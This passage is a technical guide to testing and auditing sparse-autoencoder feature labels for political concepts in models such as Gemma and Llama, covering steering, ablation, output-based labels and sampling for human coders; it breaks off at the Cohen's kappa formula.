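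Choosing which features belong in a group is difficult. Features for Republicans and Democrats probably have similar directions, so grouping by direction could put the two parties together. A k-sparse probe trained on texts with known parties would avoid this, but it could pick up features for style, such as Tam's feature for formal, numbered tweets. Researchers would have to check each feature individually and apply the same inclusion rule to both parties.

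## Testing a label by changing the feature and watching the output

Most of the tests so far concern the text on which a feature fires. But someone who wants to make a chatbot less partisan by weakening a feature needs to know what the feature does to the model's output, and a label can be right about the text and wrong about the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "political events and milestones" but promotes words for days, weekends and months. Perhaps it fires when a text mentions an election and helps the model write when the election took place. The label "political events" would be good for finding such passages, but anyone who strengthened the feature to get more political text would probably get dates.

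### Early labels that failed a causal test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of claim on the labels OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. These neurons fired on only 64 percent of the test sentences that fitted their labels, and the labels covered half of the sentences on which the neurons fired.

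To test a neuron's effect on the output, the researchers ran the model on two prompts and copied the neuron's value from one run into the other. For example, if a neuron carries the year, copying its value from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Changing a single neuron did not work on any task they tried, so they also copied groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the same concept. On most tasks, these groups changed the answer about as often as random groups of the same size. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the concept changed it much more often, so the test could detect an effect.

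A political version of this test could copy a feature's value from a prompt about Elizabeth Warren into the prompt "Mitt Romney belongs to the". If the feature represents party membership, "Democratic" should become more likely. The 2023 results are for neurons, which are harder to label, so they don't show how often SAE features would fail. But they are a good reason not to treat a high simulation score as evidence about a feature's effect on the output.

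### Ablation and steering

Ablation switches a feature off. The researcher subtracts what the feature adds to the model's activity and lets the model continue:

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Researchers ablate a feature by setting its activation to zero, though some use its average instead. A change in the output suggests that the model was using the feature. No change is harder to interpret, because another feature may carry the same information. For example, ablating a general feature for Republican politicians would not change the output on a sentence about Trump if a separate Trump feature fired in its place.

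Steering adds the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat d_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Unlike ablation, steering works on any prompt, including prompts where the feature would not fire. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction, which differs from switching the feature off. It also need not produce the opposite concept. For feature 100228, the tokens at the other end of the list are words for rain, so a negative $\alpha$ might produce text about weather rather than Democrats.

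Activation data can't replace intervention experiments. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations and outputs on natural text don't, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Two models could give the same outputs for every activation that natural text produces and still respond differently when an intervention pushes their activations in a direction that natural text never does.

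With access to the model's weights, however, researchers can estimate the effect of a small push cheaply. If $F(h)$ is the log-probability of a particular answer, such as "Republican", then

$$F(h + \alpha \hat d_i) - F(h) \approx \alpha\, \hat d_i \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

where the gradient $\nabla F(h)$ measures how sensitive the answer is to each part of the model's activity. Guo and colleagues tested a similar estimate for ablation on four combinations of model and SAE, using tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. It predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases where ablation had an effect. Predictions from linear probes were right in only 17 to 35 percent. That is worse than a coin toss because the probes read only the last token and often predicted no effect at all, which counted as a mistake.

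### What to compare a steered text with

Almost any large steering change to a model's activations will alter what it writes, so a steering test needs comparisons. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, reports on 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match the peak activations of real features. Depending on the layer, 69 to 85 percent of the random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the real features, which the researchers had filtered beforehand. The other 15 to 31 percent of random directions did change the output consistently, so a visible change is weak evidence for a label unless it is the change the label predicts.

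*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds another comparison, a randomly chosen feature from the same dictionary steered at the same strength. For a partisan label, a feature about cooking and a feature about elections in general would both be useful comparisons. The elections feature would show whether steering the labeled feature makes the text partisan or only political.

The strength of the push also has to vary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest push that raised a model's rate of refusing requests by 10 percentage points. Among 100 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the smallest effective push ranged from 2 to 10, and 12 features missed the target even at 20. They also discarded about 24 percent of the results at layer 20 because the text was too short, repetitive or incoherent. A single strength would have been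 too weak for some features and might have degraded the model's text for others.

Features with many similar neighbours tended to need smaller pushes. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because steering one feature also moves the model along its neighbours' directions, in proportion to their cosine similarity. If a Republican feature and a Democratic one had a similarity of 0.4, a push of 6 along the first would add 2.4 along the second. The text could then mention both parties more often, so raters should judge how political the text is separately from which side it takes.

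Non-political prompts show whether the effect spreads to unrelated subjects. A rater who knows that a feature's label is "anti-Biden rhetoric" may find such rhetoric in an ambiguous sentence, so blind rating matters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave a language model the label and three sets of texts, one from steering the feature and two from steering random features, and asked which set matched the label. A rater could do the same for each prompt. With 12 prompts, a rater who guessed would get four right on average, and eight or more only about 2 percent of the time.

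### Steering partisan features in Llama

Tam steered five features from the SAE trained on congressional tweets by adding each feature's direction at layer 18 of both the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam also steered with the probe's full partisan direction for comparison. Each direction was tested at five strengths (−6, −3, 0, 3 and 6) on 12 prompts about political, scientific and everyday subjects, which produced 360 texts per model. Two of the features concerned policy, and Tam read 9036 as anti-Biden rhetoric and 19268 as progressive advocacy. The other three concerned style.

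This table summarises Tam's examples for the policy features. "DEI" refers to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in the federal government.

| Prompt and feature | Base model, no push | Base model, push of 6 | Instruct model, push of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEI, 9036 | Defends the programmes as required by law | Calls them "a joke" | Describes their aims |
| DEI, 19268 | Defends the programmes as required by law | Calls them a moral imperative | Describes their aims |
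| Abortion access, 19268 | Calls it a right | Calls it a right and criticises the ban on federal funding | Says that opinions differ |
| Cooking a steak, 9036 | Gives cooking advice | Gives the same advice | Gives cooking advice |

The first row is the best evidence, because the base model's position reversed under steering. The effect of feature 19268 is less clear. The base model already favoured DEI programmes and abortion access without steering, and its steered answer on abortion began with the same words as the unsteered one. Someone who saw only the steered text could easily credit the feature with a position the model would have taken anyway.

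Feature 9036 also shows that a label can describe a feature's inputs correctly but fail to predict its effect on the output. Its label, attacks on the administration, reasonably described the tweets that activated it most strongly. Pushing the feature in the base model produced contempt for DEI programmes, which fits the label only loosely. In the Instruct model, it produced a balanced description, even though Tam had trained the SAE on that model's activations.

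Tam concludes that the training that turned the base model into a chat model cut the connection between partisan features and the text. *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam's earlier study, suggests that some of the connection remains. Tam pushed the Instruct model along the full partisan direction, by 15 to 30 percent of the size of its activity, on 150 political prompts. When the prompt was "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for a fairer system, while a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" and a quotation, which Tam could not trace, attributed to a real Republican congressman. The later study may have missed this connection because single features are too narrow or because its pushes were too weak. The two studies measured the strength of a push differently, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

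Even the full direction did not reliably control political position. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. When asked where to move, a question with no explicit political content, it recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice about cars and home energy hardly changed. With the direction ablated, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but gave a conservative argument against Medicare for All. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed.

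These experiments show that steering can produce partisan text, but they are a small test of labels. They cover one model family, and the features come from one SAE trained on tweets. The feature experiment used only 12 prompts, and Tam reports no comparison with random directions and no blind ratings.

### Why a shift in the partisan score is not an effect

Tam also reports how far each push moved the partisan score, which is the projection of the model's activity onto the probe's direction $\hat\omega$. At a strength of 6, feature 9036 raised the score by 1.46 and feature 19268 lowered it by 1.28. The shifts were identical in the base and Instruct models, despite the difference in their texts. This had to be so, as the algebra shows:

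$$(h + \alpha \hat d_i)\cdot\hat\omega - h\cdot\hat\omega = \alpha\,(\hat d_i\cdot\hat\omega)$$

The original activity $h$ cancels out, so the shift depends only on the strength and the angle between two fixed directions. It is the same whatever the model writes.

Even a meaningless direction would usually move the score. The activity of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/64 with $\hat\omega$. A push of 6 would then change the score by about 0.09, more than half of the 0.166 gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweet. A study that reported only score shifts could therefore make random directions look partisan. Evidence of an effect has to come from the text or from the probabilities of the next tokens.

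### Labels based on the output

One way to label a feature for steering is to describe its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two methods. The first gives the explainer the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit list. The second strengthens the feature on 32 short passages and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. In the test with three sets of texts, for features of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the judge matched ordinary input-based labels to the right set 49.2 percent of the time and the output-based labels 56.5 and 54.9 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33.3 percent.

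Output-based labels are therefore better for this purpose, but they still fail often, and they did worse at predicting which inputs activate a feature. For Gemma, combining the two kinds of evidence improved the results on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. Among 100 features whose input-based and output-based descriptions had both passed their tests, the two descriptions were similar for only 41 percent.

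Output-based labels are also useful for politics because they don't require a corpus in which the feature fires. The researchers took features that Neuronpedia classed as dead and built new texts from their output-based descriptions and tokens. These texts activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream. A feature for a politician who became prominent after 2020 might never fire on the Pile, but its promoted tokens could still include the politician's name if the model had learned about that politician.

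However, a feature's promoted tokens only predict the effect of changing it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested this prediction by strengthening each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring whether its promoted tokens became more likely, which they called the output score. The input score was the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that were also among its promoted tokens. Few features scored high on both. In Gemma 2, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, while both were low in the layers between.

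Feature 100228 is at layer 20, near the middle of its model, so "Republican" among its promoted tokens is weak evidence that strengthening the feature would make the model write about Republicans. Some features in that layer do steer well. Arad and colleagues tested features from the same layer of the same model on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The features averaged 0.293, and keeping only those with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average to 0.546. The same filter helped less at layer 31, where the average rose from 0.387 to 0.470. Steering did worse than asking the model to include the concept, which scored 1.07 at both layers.

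### An agent that tests both sides of a label

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes separate descriptions of a feature's input and output and an explanation of how they are connected. It tests all three, revises whichever fails and repeats this for up to ten rounds.

To test the label on inputs, the agent writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others on similar subjects that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the first group that activates the feature and the share of the second group that doesn't. Both shares must reach 0.8, so the label "US politicians" would fail for a feature that fires only on Republicans if half of the first group were about Democrats.

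To test the description against the output, the agent changes the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. The description gains credit for the promoted tokens it covers and loses credit for the suppressed tokens it includes. If a feature promoted "Republican" and suppressed "Democratic", the description "names of American parties" would lose credit for including "Democratic", but "the Republican Party" would not.

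On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's input score was 91.4 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for an earlier agent. Its output score was 66.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for labels from the token-change method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. DAFI had an advantage in the output comparison because it could revise its descriptions using the same score, while the older method writes each label once. When a different language model repeated the judging, its pass or fail decisions on output descriptions matched the original ones 87.1 percent of the time.

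The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature. A dictionary of 131,072 features would take roughly 99 billion tokens, so the method suits a shortlist of political features better than a whole dictionary.

Liu and colleagues also examined 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3 percent of the features, different but related meanings for 63.7 percent, and no established connection for the remaining 7 percent. In one case, Neuronpedia's label was "Mswati III, monarch of Swaziland". The feature fired on Mswati and Swaziland, but it promoted "Prince", "Royal" and "King". The label would work for a search, but amplifying the feature would be more likely to produce text about royalty in general than about this king.

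None of these features was chosen for its political content, and the output score measures a feature's effect on tokens, not on the political position of the text. A feature that promotes "abortion" could lead to text on either side of the debate, so to check a label that claims a stance, someone still has to read what the model writes.

### Pushes outside the model's normal range

In all these experiments, changing a feature can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common methods cause such shifts, including replacing a layer's activity with an SAE's reconstruction. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate a mechanism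 that the model doesn't normally use for the task, and the output may still look like what the researcher expected.

The claim that a push of 6 produces partisan text holds as long as the text is partisan, even if the push puts the model in an unusual internal state. But such a state is a serious objection to the claim that the model normally uses the feature to write partisan text. A failed push is ambiguous, since it may have been too weak or may have damaged the model's writing. It doesn't count against the claim about which texts activate the feature.

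Researchers can check how unusual the state is. One measure is the size of the model's activity after the push divided by its size before. If the push is at right angles to the activity, this ratio is

$$\frac{\lVert h'\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\alpha}{\lVert h\rVert}\right)^2}$$

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a Qwen model's activity had an average size of 1,577 on the prompt and about 840 on the text it generated. A push of 1,000 would make the activity 1.18 times its original size on the prompt and 1.55 times its original size on the generated text. The same push can therefore be much more disruptive once the model starts generating text.

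A matched comparison helps to rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes interventions on Gemma 3 at two consecutive tokens. Both moved the model's activity about equally far from normal, but they had very different effects on the confidence it expressed, which general disruption would not explain. For a partisan feature, random directions with the same size ratio would serve a similar purpose. Researchers can also avoid straight-line pushes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curved region where the model's natural activations lie, but researchers first have to map that region for the concept.

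The simplest precaution is to keep the feature's activation close to values it reaches on real text. Guo and colleagues found that their gradient estimate predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features when the change was as large as the feature's maximum observed activation. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features.

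Tam's pushes may have been well outside the feature's normal range. Feature 32143, the formal-style feature, had activations between 0.9 and 1.6 on the 84 prompts in the Instruct model. If the SAE's directions have a length of about 1, a push of 6 is nearly four times the largest of those activations, although the feature may fire more strongly on tweets. Repeating the experiment at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would show whether the base model's text changes within the normal range.

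## Auditing a set of political labels before relying on it

Steering tests one feature at a time, but some studies draw conclusions from the labels of many features at once. *When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025; revised June 2026) compared two chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked to answer political questions as a conservative would, Llama often refused, while Gemma seldom did. Kabir argues that Llama refused because it lacks the internal features it would need to reason from that viewpoint, not because of a safety rule. Part of Kabir's evidence comes from Neuronpedia's labels.

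### A conclusion that rests partly on labels

Kabir used 1,000 two-choice questions about political views, set 126 aside for evaluation, and ran them through one public dictionary for Gemma and one for Llama. Feature 100228 is in the Gemma dictionary. Across the 126 statements, 18,458 different features fired in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. On an average statement, Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features as Llama.

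Kabir describes these as political features, but the count includes every feature that fired on a statement, and some probably respond to punctuation or to the form of a question. The count doesn't use labels, so bad labels can't have caused the gap, but it also doesn't show that the gap has anything to do with politics. A second count covered features that fired more often, or more strongly, on positive than on negative versions of the other 874 questions. By this measure Gemma had 368 and 334 features, and Llama had 157 and 167, so the ratio fell to about two.

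Kabir then gave GPT-4o-mini the Neuronpedia labels of the features active on each statement and asked it to choose the statement's topic from 12 categories and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Most of its ratings of 5 went to answers that no category fitted. These "confident failures" made up 69 percent of the results for Llama and 39 percent for Gemma. GPT-4o-mini also rated how well each list of labels formed a single theme. Llama's ratings clustered around 2 out of 5, while Gemma's were higher on average and more varied.

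These results don't show whether the features or the labels were poor. If an explainer had described Llama's features badly, GPT-4o-mini would have failed in the same way even if the features were as political as Gemma's. Kabir doesn't report which explainers or methods produced the two sets of labels. The evaluator's prompt also included the statement itself and an instruction to ignore it, so some of the successes may not have come from the labels. Kabir also reports 34 correct classifications for military spending, although only 1 percent of the 1,000 statements, or about ten, are on that topic. The figures may be percentages, or the evaluator may have judged some statements more than once.

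Finally, Kabir ablated 71 features in Gemma, and the model's refusal rate rose sharply on most topics. Kabir chose these features by their activations, so this result doesn't depend on labels either. But Kabir reports no comparison with ablating 71 other features, and removing that many might disrupt the model whatever they represent. Kabir also counted any failure to choose an answer as a refusal, so ablating features that help the model handle two-choice questions could produce the same result.

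| Kabir's finding | Depends on labels? | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama refuses more often when asked to answer as a conservative | No | Safety training |
| Gemma has 7.3 times as many active features per statement | No | Differences between the dictionaries |
| Gemma's labels are better for identifying topics | Yes | Better labels, or longer lists of them |
| Ablating 71 features makes Gemma refuse more | No | General disruption |

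The difference in behaviour between Gemma and Llama is the most secure finding. It appeared when Kabir gave the models personas, and again when Kabir steered them with the average difference between liberal and conservative answers, a method that requires no SAE. Depending on the layer and direction of steering, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from nearly 100 percent down to 45 percent, and Llama's only from 96 to 80 percent. Even if every label were wrong, the two models would still differ in how easily they take a conservative position, but the claim that Llama's features are less political would lose support.

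### Differences between the two dictionaries

Kabir argues that the comparison is largely controlled, because both dictionaries have about 131,000 features and were trained on similar texts. But the dictionaries differ in other ways. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama dictionary on the base model in *Llama Scope*, and Kabir applied it to the chat model. Kabir cites earlier work suggesting that this is acceptable, but the dictionary may still lack features specific to the chat model, possibly including some that matter for adopting a persona.

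Sparsity also affects the count directly. If $L$ features fire on an average token, a statement of $T$ tokens can activate at most about $TL$ different features. For the Gemma dictionary, $L$ is about 81. To produce the whole gap through sparsity, the Llama dictionary would need an $L$ of about

$$\frac{81}{7.3} \approx 11$$

assuming that features recur across tokens equally often in both. That would be very sparse compared with the 64 active features in Tam's dictionary for the same Llama model, so sparsity probably explains only part of the gap. Kabir also left out features that fired on the marker at the start of each text, and this rule may have removed more features from one dictionary than from the other.

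As a simple control, researchers could repeat the count on statements about cooking or sport. If Gemma again had about seven times as many active features, the gap would be a general property of the models or dictionaries. To find out which, researchers could train SAEs of the same design on both chat models, using the same texts. For the topic test, one explainer could relabel both sets of features from the same number of examples.

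Tam's probe could distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets using the activity of the same chat model, which is some evidence that Llama's problem isn't a lack of political information. Recognising a party's tweets is different from arguing its case, so this doesn't refute Kabir's explanation. But it suggests that a public dictionary with few recognisable political features is weak evidence that the model itself has few such features.

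### Testing labels on new speeches

Labels can support a conclusion more directly if researchers test them on new text. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, with a method called HypotheSAEs. They represented each of 114,000 excerpts from US congressional speeches of 2005 to 2007 as an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole excerpt, and trained an SAE on these embeddings. A regression then selected the 20 of the SAE's 4,096 features that best predicted the speaker's party, and GPT-4o labelled them.

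GPT-4o-mini next read 12,000 excerpts that the researchers had held back and marked which ones fitted each label, without using the features' activations. Of the 20 labels, 15 were significant predictors of party after a correction for multiple tests. In a larger run, 33 of 100 labels were significant, and 28 of those remained so after the researchers controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to the parties. If a label misdescribed its feature but predicted party on new speeches, the finding about the speeches would still hold.

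Movva and colleagues also proved how much a label's errors can affect such a finding. Let $Y$ be 1 for a Republican speaker and 0 for a Democrat, and let $Z$ be 1 when the feature fires. The separation score is the difference in the share of Republicans between speeches where the feature fires and speeches where it doesn't:

$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

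If $\hat Z$ is 1 when a speech fits the label, and $P$ and $R$ are the label's precision and recall, then

$$\left|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)\right| \le \frac{1 - \min(P, R)}{\min\left(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\, \Pr[Z = 0]\right)}$$

For a rare subject, the denominator is close to 1. Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.20. If precision and recall are both at least 0.9, the label's own score must be at least about 0.10. If one of them is only 0.6, the formula gives no positive lower bound, so the label might not separate the parties at all.

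Predicting party is not the same as describing political differences, however. The label with the largest separation score on the Republican side, at 0.30, was about the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine request in the Senate. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so they probably handled more of its daily business. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, tried to reduce this problem. Researchers first divide the texts into groups, such as procedural and policy speeches. The method then subtracts each group's averages from the activations and from the party variable, so that it selects features that separate the parties within groups:

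$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \bar z_{g(i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y_{g(i)}$$

Here $g(i)$ is the group that contains speech $i$. The method also gives more weight to speeches from small groups. On the same congressional speeches, it found patterns about economic performance and border security that the original method had missed. Two experts rated the new patterns 3.25 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.75 for those that only the original method found. This is weak evidence, and procedural patterns remained common in both sets.

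Subtracting averages works only if a pattern favours the same party in every group. Criticism of the government predicted Democrats in the speeches of 2005 to 2007, when George W. Bush was president, but Tam's feature for attacks on the Biden administration fired most strongly on Republican tweets. In data that cover several presidencies, these opposite links could cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues recommend a method that lets a feature's link with party vary between groups.

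### Agreement among explainers and experts

Most dictionaries come without anything like a speaker's party to test the labels against. *DECODE* uses agreement instead. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) label each feature. Llama scores every label by fuzzing and detection, and embedding scoring, which needs no scorer, adds a third measure. The program splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. For a group $k$ that contains phrases from $E_k$ of the $N$ explainers, the agreement score is

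$$S_k = \frac{E_k - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{j \in k} w_j$$

where $w_j$ is one divided by the number of phrases in the label that phrase $j$ came from. The feature's overall score is the sum over all groups divided by $N$, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

For example, feature 7648 has one label about political leaders, one about conservative viewpoints and one about the "far-right Heritage Foundation". If each label counts as one phrase and the program groups the last two together, the group's score is $\frac{1}{2}(1+1) = 1$ and the feature's score is 0.33. The program would then treat "conservative" and "far-right" as agreement, although a political audit needs to find the difference between them.

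In a case study, three interpretability researchers used DECODE to sort all 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B into five categories, one for good labels and four for failures.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
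| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts found that about half of the features had good labels and that most failures came from the features themselves. But each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier sorted the rest. One of DECODE's developers prepared a reference set of 233 features with help from a language model. On this set, each expert's results had an average F1 score of about 0.4 across the categories, and combining the three experts raised it to 0.62. The totals are therefore rough, and they aren't specific to political features.

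A rule that used only automated measures did slightly worse than the individual experts, at 0.36. It also classified 58 percent of the noisy features as well-explained, so anyone who accepts labels on automated scores alone would accept many for features that have no coherent meaning.

None of the categories covers political framing, so a loaded label and a neutral one could both count as well-explained. Agreement between explainers doesn't solve this, because they learned from similar web text and may share the same associations. If three explainers each wrongly add "far-right" to 20 percent of labels for conservative features, and their mistakes are independent, all three would err on only $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent, of those features. If they all err on the same features, the figure is 20 percent, and requiring agreement removes none of the errors. DECODE's developers acknowledge that agreement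 may reflect shared bias, which is why they added the scores. But the scores mostly fail to detect framing, and Llama, which produced two of the three scores, was also one of the explainers.

### Defining the concept and finding its features

An audit should therefore combine checks that are unlikely to share the same mistake. Suppose a research group wants to use SAE features to count how often a chatbot mentions Republican and Democratic politicians. It should first write a definition that coders can apply without seeing any features. For example, a text might count as Republican if it refers to someone who held or sought office for the US Republican Party. The group has to decide in advance whether the definition covers former members, party staff and references such as "the Texas governor".

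The definition also determines which later tests matter. Counting mentions requires good recall but no steering tests, while making a chatbot less partisan requires evidence about its output. The group should also list what else might separate the parties in its texts, such as year, topic, chamber and format, so that it can compare the parties in texts that match on these factors.

Next, the group collects every feature that might track the concept. Searching the labels for "Republican" can find some of them, but it misses any relevant feature with a wrong label. The group should also run texts with known parties through the SAE and rank the features by how well they separate the parties. Tam's ranking by probe weight does this without using the feature labels. Tam also measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the partisan direction in the model's activity. The two measures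 can give different results, because a feature can point in a partisan direction but hardly ever fire. The group should also include features with directions similar to those already found, since absorption may have moved prominent politicians into features of their own.

An audit should test features on texts that were not used to find them. Movva and colleagues kept all excerpts from each speech in the same data split, because otherwise a feature could score well on a test just because other excerpts from the same speech were in the training data. For politicians' texts, keeping everything by the same author in one split would be safer.

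### Relabelling and scoring the candidates

At least three explainers, preferably from different companies, should then each relabel every candidate several times from the same examples, because a single run can produce a poor label. In a test on restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten labels for each of 20 features. The median F1 score was 0.79 for the best label of each feature and 0.53 for the worst. The best labels together explained 76 percent of the variation in customers' ratings, compared with 61 percent for the worst. For one feature, the best label was about disputes over bills and refunds, while a low-scoring label was about managers responding to a problem.

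Trying more labels soon brings little improvement, however. Five attempts raised the F1 score by only 0.01 over three. On the congressional speeches, using a single label per feature reduced the number of significant results only from 15 to 14. In a political audit, repeated labelling is useful mainly because it exposes disagreements between labels. A feature labelled "Republican senators", "US politicians" and "conservative views" needs a closer look, whichever label scores best.

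The group then scores the competing labels with hard negatives, which for a Republican feature should include texts about Democrats, texts about conservatives abroad and non-political uses of the same words. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a stability check for such scores. Researchers repeat the test on several random draws and treat the scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is below 0.5. They also compare the top-ranked features from each draw, which should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Detection scores had an ICC below 0.5 in the paper's own experiments, so an audit should average over many draws.

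Next, the auditor swaps in another politician's name and checks whether the explainer describes the same passages differently. If a label changes in tone, the auditor sends both the new and original versions to the human coders.

### Measuring what the features miss

Features with accurate labels can still miss instances of the concept, so the group has to measure recall on texts that people have coded and that were chosen without using the features. The texts should come from the chatbot the group wants to study, because recall may be different on tweets or speeches. Coding enough of them is often the step that takes the most work. If 2 percent of the chatbot's answers mention a Republican politician, coders would have to read about 5,000 answers to find 100 that do. Searching for politicians' names would take less work, but it would leave out indirect references, which the features may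 also be more likely to miss.

Precision and recall then allow the group to correct its counts. If the features fire on $n$ texts, the estimated number of texts that contain the concept is

$$\hat N = \frac{n\,P}{R}$$

The earlier example had counts of 600 Republican and 950 Democratic mentions, with recalls of 0.60 and 0.95. If precision is perfect, dividing each count by its recall gives 1,000 for both parties, and the apparent difference disappears. But recall is an estimate. If the group measured the 0.60 on 100 texts, the margin of error is about 10 points, and the corrected Republican count could be from about 860 to 1,190.

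A probe shows whether the model contains the missing information. The group can predict the coders' answers separately from the model's full activity, from all SAE features, from the selected features only, and from a language model's judgement of which texts fit the labels, then compare the accuracy. Movva and colleagues made a similar comparison, starting from embeddings. On the congressional speeches, accuracy fell only when they reduced the 4,096 features to 20, not when they replaced those 20 with their labels. On restaurant reviews, it fell mainly when they replaced the features with labels.

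In Tam's study of congressional tweets, the gap between probes on the model's activations and on the SAE's features was small. A group that finds a small gap there but a large one at the next step has probably left out relevant features. If performance drops only at the last step, the labels are the likely problem, though the language model that applies them may also be making mistakes.

A single left-right probe can mix different political concepts. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that this is a general weakness of single-axis analysis. They learned directions for four political dimensions in eight open models and report that these directions separated concepts that a single axis would confuse. An audit of party labels could likewise use one probe for party and others for positions on economic and social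 issues. This would make it easier to recognise a feature that tracks opposition to abortion but not party.

### Intervening only where the use requires it

If the group plans to change the chatbot's output, it should steer or ablate the selected features at strengths they reach on real text. Kabir's study shows why a comparison with random features matters. Auditors could ablate several random sets of 71 features that fire about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. They could also ask two-choice questions about non-political subjects. If only ablating the selected features increased refusals, and only on political questions, that would be much better evidence that those features carry political content.

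The size of a group of features can also be misleading. Kabir measured how much each selected feature changed the model's next-token predictions after "In my opinion,". In Gemma, the median effect was zero and the largest was 0.88. Llama's largest effect was smaller, at 0.25, but its average was 0.018, compared with 0.002 for Gemma. A few of Gemma's 71 features may therefore account for most of the effect of ablating them, so an audit should test the strongest ones separately.

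### How many labels to check

People can't read every label in a large dictionary, but a random sample can estimate the error rate. If $p$ is the expected error rate and $E$ is the margin of error, the number of labels needed for 95 percent confidence is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

To estimate an error rate of about 20 percent within 8 points, this gives

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.08^2} \approx 96$$

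Halving the margin to 4 points would require checking about 384 labels. A small set needs fewer checks, so if it has only 300 political labels, checking 73 is enough for the 8-point margin.

Comparing the parties requires a larger sample. With 96 Republican labels and 96 Democratic ones, the margin of error for the difference between their error rates is about 11 points. Reducing it to 8 points would take about 192 labels for each party. With samples of 96, error rates of 15 percent for one party and 22 percent for the other would not show that the labels are less reliable for one party.

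The sample has to be drawn at random from the labels that the group plans to use. Labels with the highest scores will probably have fewer errors than the rest, and DECODE deliberately sends people many features that are difficult for its classifier, so neither selection would give a fair estimate of the error rate. Even if the group found no errors in 96 randomly chosen labels, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

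### Coders with different politics

Human coders should check each sampled label against activating examples and hard negatives. DECODE's case study suggests reading the examples before the labels. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases first and later reversed three decisions, while the two who began with the examples showed no such effect.

Coders should judge wording separately. They should include people from the left, the right and the centre, and none of them should know which explainer wrote a label or what the other coders decided. They can mark each label as neutral or loaded, and say which side it favours. Loaded wording is acceptable if the feature depends on it, so the coders also need the test results showing what makes the feature fire.

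Simple percentages exaggerate how well coders agree, because two people who call most labels neutral will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

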